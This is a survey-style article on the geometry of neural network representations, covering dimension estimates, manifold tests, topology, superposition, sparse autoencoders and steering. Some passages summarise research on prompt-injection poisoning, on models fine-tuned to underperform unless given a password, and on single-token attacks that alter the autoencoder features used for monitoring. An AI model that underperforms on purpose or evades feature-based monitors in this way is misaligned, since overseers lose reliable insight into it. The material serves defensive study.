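Published estimates of the dimension are far smaller than the number of coordinates. *Twins* (2026) gives a dimension of about 15 for the 768-coordinate image features of SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 for language models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the dimension at each layer of six language models and found that every model's highest value was between 19 and 22. It was 19.2 for the smallest GPT-2 and 20.2 for GPT-2 XL, which has twice as many coordinates and 12 times as many parameters.

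The estimate also changes from layer to layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 20-word snippets through five 32-layer language models and estimated the dimension from the last token's representation. In four of the models, the estimate rose to a peak between layers 6 and 20, then fell. The peak was much lower when they shuffled the words, and untrained models didn't have one. The peak came roughly where simple classifiers began to do fairly well at reading grammar and meaning from the representations. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the model forms an abstract representation of its input in these layers.

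All of these estimates depend on the size of the neighborhood. At very small distances, noise adds dimensions that the surface doesn't have, and at large distances the surface's curvature affects the estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended TwoNN to more distant neighbors, such as the 64th and the 128th, so researchers can vary the scale. Cheng and colleagues used this version and chose by eye a range of scales where the estimate was roughly constant.

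Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that the estimated dimension can depend on how often each word is repeated in the sample. With neighborhoods of 128 points, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the 10,000 samples of each kind contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so on average a noun appeared about four times and a preposition more than 230 times. Since representations of the same word tend to lie close together, most of a noun's 128 nearest neighbors had to be other nouns, while a preposition's neighbors could all be the same preposition in other sentences. The noun estimate therefore described how nouns differ from each other, while the preposition estimate described how a single preposition varies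 with its context. When they used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions with 400 sentences for each word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

They derived a simple rule for when this happens. If each word has m samples and the estimator compares the distances to the (k/2)th and kth nearest neighbors, other words begin to affect the result when k reaches m. Once k/2 reaches m, both distances must be to other words. The rule has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the measurements at every scale from 16 to 512 neighbors. Mabrok's estimates are vulnerable to the same problem because they use every token position in ordinary text, where common words recur many times. The two nearest neighbors of "the" may well be other occurrences of "the".

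### Rising estimates and a theorem against them

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They prove that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can't increase the intrinsic dimension. Neural network layers have such constants, at least for inputs of bounded size, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. But the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of almost every network measured, so the estimates can't be following the true dimension, even with a constant error. For language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer, because prompts form a countable set and any countable set has dimension zero.

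They attribute the rise in the estimates to changes in the distances between representations. In the early layers of language models, the representations grow longer and move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbors increase by similar amounts. Suppose every point has neighbors at distances of 1 and 1.2, which gives an estimate of 1/ln 1.2 ≈ 5.5. If both distances grow by 1, their ratio falls to 2.2/2 = 1.1 and the estimate rises to 10.5. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely track a measure of how evenly the variance spreads over perpendicular directions, and they suggest interpreting the estimates as a measure of that spread.

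The theorem rules out the literal reading of the estimates, but they may still describe the space usefully at one particular scale. Consider a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, with sample points about 0.01 apart. Any estimator would give it a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 before the stretch as well. On this interpretation, the peak in the middle layers reflects how many directions the model has amplified enough to show up in the sample. This would fit the lower peak for shuffled text, which gives the model less structure to amplify.

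### The narrow cone and dominant coordinates

Intrinsic dimension is a local property, so it can't show where in the space the points lie. In many models they lie in a narrow cone around one direction, a pattern called anisotropy. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token representations of different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 (an angle of 78°) in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 (37°) in Pythia-6.9B.

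Representations may form a cone only because the cloud of points is off-center. Suppose 4,095 coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one coordinate is always 128. That coordinate adds 128² = 16,384 to the dot product of any two representations, and each representation has a squared length of about 20,479. The average cosine is therefore 0.8, as in Pythia. Subtracting the average representation from every point would remove the cone without changing the distances between points.

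Transformers often have a few coordinates with unusually large values. When such a coordinate also varies, it dominates distances as well as angles. If it had a standard deviation of 64 and the other 4,095 coordinates each had a standard deviation of 1, it would contribute about as much to the average squared distance as all the others together. This can ruin a search for similar texts by cosine or distance, but a trained classifier can give the coordinate a small weight. Whether the cone matters therefore depends on how an application uses the representations.

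Cosine similarity also depends on which representations researchers compare. According to Schulte and Rügamer, an earlier study found that it rises through the layers of Llama, whereas the average similarity in their own study hardly changed. The earlier study compared tokens within one prompt, which attention mixes together layer by layer. The nearly constant average in Schulte and Rügamer's study suggests that the cone doesn't cause the rise and fall of the dimension estimates.

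### The gap between images and texts

Models that place images and texts in one space usually keep the two apart. *Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2025) trained a CLIP model on 12 million captioned images and measured the cosine similarity between images and their own captions or labels. The averages on five datasets were only 0.38 to 0.47. Images occupied one small region and texts another, a separation called the modality gap. ImageBind also places images far from their correct labels and appears to have the same gap.

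CLIP's training does little to close the gap. For each image, the loss turns the similarities with all captions in the batch into probabilities, and it is lower when the right caption has a higher probability. Only differences between similarities affect these probabilities, so an image with similarities of 0.45 to the right caption and 0.25 to a wrong one gets the same loss as an image with 0.95 and 0.75. Eslami and de Melo offer a similar explanation. They also suspect that the gap arises because CLIP's separate image and text encoders can drift apart during training.

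To test these ideas, they trained one model with a shared encoder for both kinds of input. Another model, AlignCLIP, adds a loss that pushes images with different content apart.

| Model | Image–label similarity, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | Image–label similarity, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.41 | 31.4% | 0.40 | 61.6% | 19.9% |
| Shared encoder | 0.57 | 32.1% | 0.54 | 56.9% | 18.2% |
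| AlignCLIP | 0.63 | 32.8% | 0.64 | 69.4% | 18.8% |

Both changes narrowed the gap, which supports the proposed causes. But the shared encoder alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and on flower photographs. AlignCLIP was better on CIFAR-10 but still slightly worse than CLIP on flowers. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy, and AlignCLIP's gains may come mostly from spreading out the images.

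A simpler remedy is to move all image embeddings by the average difference Δ between texts and images. This preserves the distances between images but adds Δ · t to an image's score for each text t. Because Δ · t varies between texts, the shift can change which label scores highest. Eslami and de Melo argue that such shifts distort the relationships between images and unrelated texts.

### Testing for a smooth surface

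TwoNN gives a dimension estimate whether or not the data lie on a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings do. Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that a language model uses to represent the tokens of its vocabulary. They are inputs to the first layer, unlike an encoder's final outputs, which are also called embeddings.

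One test of whether token embeddings form a manifold counts how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension d, the count grows in proportion to rᵈ, so plotting its logarithm against log r gives a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

They also tested a looser hypothesis, a fiber bundle, which allows extra dimensions at short distances. For example, around a point in the middle of a long ribbon 1 cm wide, doubling a radius of 0.1 cm quadruples the area inside, which gives a slope of 2. Doubling a radius of 10 cm roughly doubles the area, which gives a slope of 1. In a fiber bundle, the slope can only stay the same or fall as the radius grows. A balloon on a string is not a fiber bundle, because the slope around a point on the string is 1 until the radius reaches the balloon, and then it rises.

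Robinson and colleagues ran the tests on every token of four models, with a significance threshold of 0.001:

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fiber bundle (smaller / larger radius) | Median dimension (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
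| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Only about one token in 1,000 fails the manifold test, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one real failure is enough to show that the space isn't one. The estimated dimension also varies greatly from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension throughout. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less at the smaller radius, and another quarter have 531 or more.

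The number of failures is less certain than the fact that some occur. At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would flag about 50 of GPT-2's tokens and 32 of Mistral's, which is close to the number the tests flagged. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if that correction doesn't cover the number of tokens, the smallest p-value for the manifold test stays below 0.01 in all four models when multiplied by the number of tokens. For the fiber bundle test, this is true only in GPT-2.

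A rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but sharply curved. If the surface folds back on itself, the ball contains extra points, which changes the slope. Robinson and colleagues had to judge from plots how large a radius they could safely use. The test must assume some limit on curvature, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend sharply enough.

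The cause of the irregularity is hard to infer from the flagged tokens. Robinson and colleagues point to words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "monitor", but the list for GPT-2 also includes "Malaysian" and "Thankfully". Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, which suggests that training is at least partly responsible.

### Whether irregularities reach the output

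Irregular token embeddings would matter less if later layers smoothed them out, but Robinson and colleagues argue that longer prompts can't do this reliably. They reason that if the spaces of sequences of w − 1 and w tokens were both manifolds, the space of single tokens would have to be one too. They state the underlying lemma for all topological spaces, but it is false in general. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing constructed a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma does hold for smooth surfaces, the relevant case here.

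They also prove a theorem about the model's output. Let ℓ be the number of coordinates, w the length of the context window, and d the dimension of a manifold that contains all the token embeddings. Suppose someone collects m output tokens, where

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

When this condition holds, the output of a generic transformer (all but a negligible set of possible transformers) contains a complete copy of the space of input sequences, including its irregularities. For Mistral, with d = 48 and both w and ℓ equal to 4,096, m must be greater than 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 narrowly misses the condition because it would need 1,038 tokens and its window holds 1,024. Pythia meets it, but Llemma does not. All four models meet it if we use the lower dimensions measured at the larger radius.

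A theorem about generic transformers may not apply to a particular trained one. The proof that language models give different prompts different representations dealt with this by following the parameters through training, but this theorem doesn't. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but leave the experiment to future work. It should be fairly easy to replace the tokens flagged as irregular with synonyms and compare how much the answers vary.

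Mabrok takes the opposite view of the later layers. He assumes that the representations in each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold, and suggests that the transformer's processing creates this structure. Besides the low dimension estimates, he reports that small neighborhoods are almost flat. He also derives that the share of representations with a margin below ε between the scores of the two most likely next tokens should grow in proportion to ε. The measured exponents, between 0.87 and 1.12, are close to the predicted value of 1. But this is weak evidence for a manifold, because almost any smooth distribution of margins would give the same result for small ε.

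Mabrok lists several ways the framework could fail. Representations may lie near a surface rather than on it, and they may jump when attention shifts or when context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. They may also form several separate pieces or contain loops. The Fisher metric, which he uses to measure distance, breaks down where the model is almost certain of the next token. He suggests checking whether the dimension estimate changes with the size of the neighborhood, since a significant change would mean that the data don't lie on a single well-defined manifold. Osman and colleagues found such a change in all eight models they tested. Running the slope test on these later layers would be another good check.

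### Clusters and loops

Persistent homology describes shape without assuming a smooth surface. It connects all points within a distance ε of each other, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all connected, and records what happens as ε grows. Take the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. They start as four separate pieces. When ε reaches 1, the sides appear and join the pieces into a loop. At ε = 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the loop. The output, called a barcode, has one bar for each piece or loop, from the ε where it appears to the ε where it vanishes. The bar for the square's loop runs from 1 to 1.41. For 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop's bar is longer, from 0.52 to 1.73, because the loop is much larger than the gaps between the points.

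Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) applied the method to small image classifiers in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*. For each image, they used the graph of connections that the image activates. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, a simple classifier trained on these graphs recovered the correct class of 70% to 83% of adversarial images. They concluded that an attack distorts the original activity more than it imitates the target class's activity.

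In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied clouds of representations in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main attack was prompt injection, which hides an instruction in a document that the model has to process. This is a much larger change than a few brightness steps in an image. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones, computed a barcode for each sample and summarized it in 41 statistics.

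Fay and colleagues call the pattern they found in the poisoned prompts topological compression. Separate pieces joined at larger distances, and there were fewer loops, but those loops lasted longer. Pieces joined at larger distances in all six models, but the number of loops did not change consistently in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and part of the pattern reversed in the last layer of two other models. Fay and colleagues report a similar pattern for two models that they fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

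A simple classifier told clean samples from poisoned ones with 100% accuracy in every layer and model, but each sample was a group of 4,096 prompts, and averaging over so many makes even a small difference obvious. The training and test groups must also have shared many prompts, because 64 groups of 4,096 require 262,144 draws and the dataset has only about 62,000 prompts. Ordinary linear classifiers separated single prompts in Mistral 7B with 87% to 100% accuracy.

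The most informative statistic was the average distance at which separate pieces join. This distance doubles if every representation doubles in length, so it measures the spread of the points more than their shape. The spread might also come from the texts, since the hidden instructions bring in new topics. As the example of nouns and prepositions shows, a more varied sample can change a geometric measurement by itself. Comparing the poisoned prompts with prompts containing harmless insertions that are equally varied would help separate these explanations.

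### Too few samples for the space

All these methods work from samples, and no sample comes close to covering a surface with 20 dimensions. A grid with ten points along each of 20 axes has 10²⁰ points, which would take about three million years to encode at a million inputs per second. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images are about enough for a grid with two points per axis.

Even a "local" neighborhood is large in so many dimensions. If 10,000 points fill a 20-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube inside it needs sides 63% as long to contain one point on average. TwoNN can still produce a stable estimate from such a sample because it combines the ratios from all points into one number. But that number is only meaningful if the dimension is about the same everywhere, and Robinson and colleagues found that it varies across token embeddings. Mapping loops, folds and separate pieces requires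 much denser samples.

The samples also come almost entirely from natural data. SigLIP's image features have 768 coordinates but, by the TwoNN estimate, vary in about 15 directions. Natural images therefore reveal little about the other 753 or so directions, while an attacker can use any direction the encoder can reach. The attacks on ImageBind, for example, left the region of natural images. Gebhart and colleagues also cite a finding that adversarial inputs are denser far from the surface where the training data lie. Researchers can sample attacked inputs directly, as Fay and colleagues did, but the resulting shape describes only the attacks in the sample.

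## Breaking the space into features

Estimates of dimension and shape treat a representation space as a cloud of points, so they can't tell us what it means for a point to move in a particular direction. To find out, many researchers try to break representations into features, such as "this picture contains a dog" or "this text is in French". They usually start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a representation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

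h(x) ≈ b + a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + a₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is a vector of length 1 that belongs to feature i, aᵢ(x) is how strongly the input x has that feature, and b is a constant. For any single input, almost all the strengths are zero. The hypothesis would fail if features did not simply add up, or if a feature needed more than one direction. If it holds, a labeled list of directions would describe the representation of any input, including inputs nobody has tried.

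### Superposition and interference

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model with 4,096 numbers per token presumably needs far more than 4,096 features. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

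To read a feature's strength, we take the dot product of the representation with the feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the representation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The nonzero readings for the two absent features are interference, which a ReLU removes here because it is negative. But if features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the representation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they add up to (0, 0), which is also the representation of an input with none of them.

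Superposition works best when features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually active, the networks stored two and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners are 72° apart, so an active feature adds 0.31 to the readings of its neighbors. A ReLU alone can't remove this positive interference, but a threshold slightly above 0.31 can.

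Features interfere much less in large spaces, because random directions there are almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about ±0.016, so ten active features with strength 1 cause interference of around √10 × 0.016 ≈ 0.05 on an absent feature. It takes about 1,000 active features to reach 0.5. Fewer are needed if someone picks an input whose interference adds up instead of canceling, which is one proposed cause of adversarial inputs.

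Superposition became popular as an explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1 and blames architectural problems that overloaded its later layers, along with weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

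This is good evidence about one image network. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. That is harder to reconcile with the finding by De Varda and colleagues that the units of different language models match only slightly better than randomly rotated ones. Both could be right, because neurons can be interpretable within each model and still differ between models.

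### Evidence that features are directions

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property of an input from its representation. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. Each probe took one layer's representations, averaged over all of an image's tokens, and predicted which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the image belonged to. The probes were about as accurate as linear classifiers on encoders built specifically for images.

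A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Rajaram and colleagues computed a steering vector for each of 50 random pairs of classes by subtracting the average representation of one class from that of the other. They then added the vector to every image token. Given a photograph of hay bales and a vector toward "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the subject. A language model scored these descriptions, and human raters largely agreed with its scores.

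The effect of the directions depended on where they came from, since vectors made from the words for the same classes steered the image tokens no better than random vectors did. Steering also became less effective in later layers, and erasing the image tokens after layer 12 had almost no effect on how coherent the descriptions were. So a direction can have a meaning at one layer and for one kind of token without having that meaning throughout the model.

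### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Probes and steering vectors require someone to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of features without labels. Its encoder turns a representation h into a much longer list of strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the representation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The second line has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with the columns of W_dec as the directions. Training minimizes

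‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero if the columns have a fixed length. Rajaram and colleagues trained five autoencoders on different layers of LLaVA-NeXT. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images. On average, only five features were active per token.

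The autoencoder's loss doesn't always favor the features the model uses. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the autoencoder minimizes (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the estimated strength and λz is the penalty. This gives z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9. This bias is easy to avoid, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

Correlated features cause a harder problem. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together, each with strength 1. Listing them separately incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the representation just as well with a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the merged feature even if later layers of the model use the two properties separately.

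Researchers test an autoencoder by replacing the original representations with its reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model performs. They also judge whether the inputs that most activate each feature share a theme. Rajaram and colleagues added a test with known concepts, measuring how many learned features are needed to rebuild one of their steering vectors. A combination of only 20 features steered the model about as well as the original vector, and these features responded to images of the expected classes.

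### How a language model counts characters on a curve

Some properties can't be represented along a single direction. The days of the week, for instance, form a cycle, and a straight line can't place Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order. A circle keeps every day next to its neighbors, but it needs two dimensions.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced a curved feature from beginning to end by studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings. The model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but it receives only tokens, which vary in length and have no visible position on a page. In one example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes ten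 characters with its space and period, so the model predicts a line break. When the passage is about tin instead, the word fits and the model writes it.

A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters used so far with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A linear probe can succeed even when the values lie on a curve, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line. On a helix with points (cos t, sin t, t/10), for example, a linear probe can recover t exactly by multiplying the third coordinate by ten.

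Gurnee and colleagues averaged the representations for each count from 1 to 150 to see what shape they formed. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. An autoencoder-like method had found ten features for the count, each active over a range. One was active from about 35 to 55 and the next from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges for larger counts. Two or three features were active at a time, and blending them approximately reproduced the whole curve.

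A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between placing the counts on a single line and giving each its own perpendicular direction. On an evenly spaced line, the vector for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Transformers also normalize the length of their representations, so counts that all point the same way would be hard to tell apart. Perpendicular directions would take 150 dimensions. When many counts share a few dimensions, the curve has to ripple, so the vector for one count is similar to those of its neighbors, negatively related to those of counts somewhat further away, and slightly similar again to those of counts beyond that. This is the same interference as in the three-feature example, spread along a curve.

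The curve also makes the computation possible. The model represents the width of previous lines on a second curve. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying their representations by learned matrices and taking dot products. Before this multiplication, the vectors for the current count and the line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. One head's matrices rotate the curves so that the cosine is nearly 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the last line break when the line is nearly full.

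One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it can't measure the distance by itself. The outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to an accurate estimate. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If 8 characters remain and the next word needs 10, the point representing this case falls on the line-break side. A simplified three-dimensional version of this boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

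Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve by changing the count in the "aluminum" example:

h_new = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average representation for a count of c. Moving the count in this way changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. Deleting those dimensions made predictions much worse mainly where a line break came next.

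This is one of the most complete accounts of any feature in a large model, but it covers a quantity that researchers could define and measure in advance. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric approach takes a lot of work and is harder to apply to concepts without an obvious scale.

### When steering along a straight line fails

Steering adds a fixed vector, so it moves representations in a straight line. If the feature is curved, that line leaves the curve. For example, on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the halfway point is (0.71, 0.71), but the midpoint of the straight line between its ends is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.29 away from the curve.

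Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The model's representations formed a curve across distributions with means between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100.

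They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average representations for 700 and 300. The mean shifted, but the predicted distribution became much too wide. When they instead moved the representation along a smooth curve fitted through the averages, the width stayed close to 100.

The straight path may pass through states that the model also reaches without steering. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions also widened, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Halfway along the path, the model may be representing uncertainty between the two means. That would still be a steering failure if the goal were a confident estimate of 500.

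To find such curves, Sarfati and colleagues used linear field probes, which are linear classifiers that each recognize one value of a continuous quantity. They trained one for each of nine means. Accuracy rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. Neighboring probes were similar enough that averaging the probes for 300 and 400 gave a good approximation of the one for 350. A probe for one pair of values worked poorly on distant pairs, a sign of curvature. Classifiers for cats, dogs and horses wouldn't vary smoothly like this, because these categories don't lie on a scale.

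This difference helps explain why straight-line steering worked for Rajaram and colleagues. Turning hay into pizza only requires reaching the second class, and the points in between don't have to be correct. Steering by the field probes is only a partial repair, because it kept the width right only for means between 300 and 500. It also requires examples with known values of the quantity. Other methods from 2026 try to avoid this by learning a general model of ordinary representations and projecting steered ones back onto it.

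### What autoencoders leave out

A list of features describes the space only if it includes most of what the model uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's representations. When they replaced those representations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

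The loss can be much larger on unfamiliar tasks. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's scores on three question-answering tests fell only slightly. When they replaced all tokens, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They suspect this happened because the autoencoder was trained mainly on captions and simple instructions, while the tests used more complex multiple-choice questions. If so, the autoencoder's features fit its training data much better than the rest of the representation space.

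Retraining an autoencoder from different random starting values also changes the list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported that autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only around 30% of them when the starting values differed. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two autoencoders could place their directions at different points on a curved feature and still describe the same curve. The rest is a serious problem for anyone who takes the features to be the model's own units. Gurnee and colleagues found their character-counting features in autoencoders of several sizes, so at least some features are stable.

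Simpler methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with standard ones on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels. The classifiers built on autoencoder features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Human raters found autoencoder features in LLaVA-NeXT only slightly easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

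The best argument for autoencoders is that they can suggest what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The learned features led them to the right quantities. But the curve they then found was a simpler description than the features, which had cut one continuous quantity into ten pieces.

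### Changing the features with one token

Features used for monitoring should stay roughly the same when the meaning of the input does. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with attacks that replace or append a single token. The experiments used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with public autoencoders, and four sets of short texts, including news headlines, film reviews and harmful requests.

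The study measured the similarity between two texts by the overlap between their most active autoencoder features. If each text has 50 and they share 15, the overlap is 30%. For each model and dataset, the study used 200 pairs of unrelated texts with a low initial overlap. The attack used gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens, ran the model with each one, and kept the token that worked best. The study repeated this at every position in the text and averaged the results, so the figures describe a typical position rather than the most vulnerable one.

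| Change to one token | Effect on the autoencoder's features |
|---|---|
| Attack toward an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubles |
| Attack away from the original text | Overlap with the original falls to about 20–30% |
| Attack on a single feature that differs between the two texts | Succeeds for more than 60% of features, and about 90% when switching one off |
| Ordinary synonym, no attack | Overlap with the original falls to 66–73% |

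The attacks failed only at activating the features that were least active for a text, many of which probably never activate on any input.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the problem lay in the autoencoder or whether the attack had changed the language model's own representation. They trained linear probes to detect the broad topic of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the topic at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less. The researchers concluded that the model's representations had hardly changed.

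That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A probe for one topic measures a single direction, so the representation could move a long way in other directions without changing the probe's output. Replacing one word in a headline of five to ten tokens can also change its meaning, in which case the features should change. The synonym test is more convincing because about 30% of the top features drop out even though the meaning stays nearly the same. Part of the reason may be that autoencoders contain many similar features that compete to be active. If only the strongest features count and two of them score 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny movement of the representation can swap them.

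The synonyms never switched the individually selected features on or off, so strongly active features seem fairly reliable when nobody is attacking. Li and colleagues don't reject autoencoders because of their results. They suggest removing the noise from the features and using attacks like theirs to find the unstable ones.

Rajaram and colleagues used projected gradient descent to alter a picture until LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, named a different class. Hundreds of the model's features changed, and the ones that changed most appeared unrelated to either the old class or the new one. The researchers had hoped to see a few features change, such as those for the two classes.

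This was a short experiment in an appendix, and the altered pictures often failed to fool the model when the question changed. An image also takes up many tokens, so hundreds of changes across all of them would be less notable than hundreds at a single token. Still, the result differs sharply from steering, where 20 features were enough to imitate a vector that also changes the class the model reports. The attack apparently produced a similar answer through changes that the autoencoder, trained on ordinary pictures, could not describe with only a few features.

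### Translating representations into text

A newer approach describes representations in English instead of breaking them into a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer receives a representation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of that representation. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the representation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this removes the need to label features afterwards, a slow and unreliable step with sparse autoencoders.

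Training starts with summaries of the preceding text and then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow more accurate reconstruction. For several Claude models, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after the summary stage and 60–80% after the reward stage. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the accuracy only a little, so they aren't a secret code.

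The descriptions can reveal plans before the model acts on them. In one test, the prompt contained the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the representation and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of the model took an English-speaking user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data with translated questions and untranslated answers.

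But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more often true. These patterns could be found because the claims can be checked against the input text, which isn't possible for claims about the model's reasoning.

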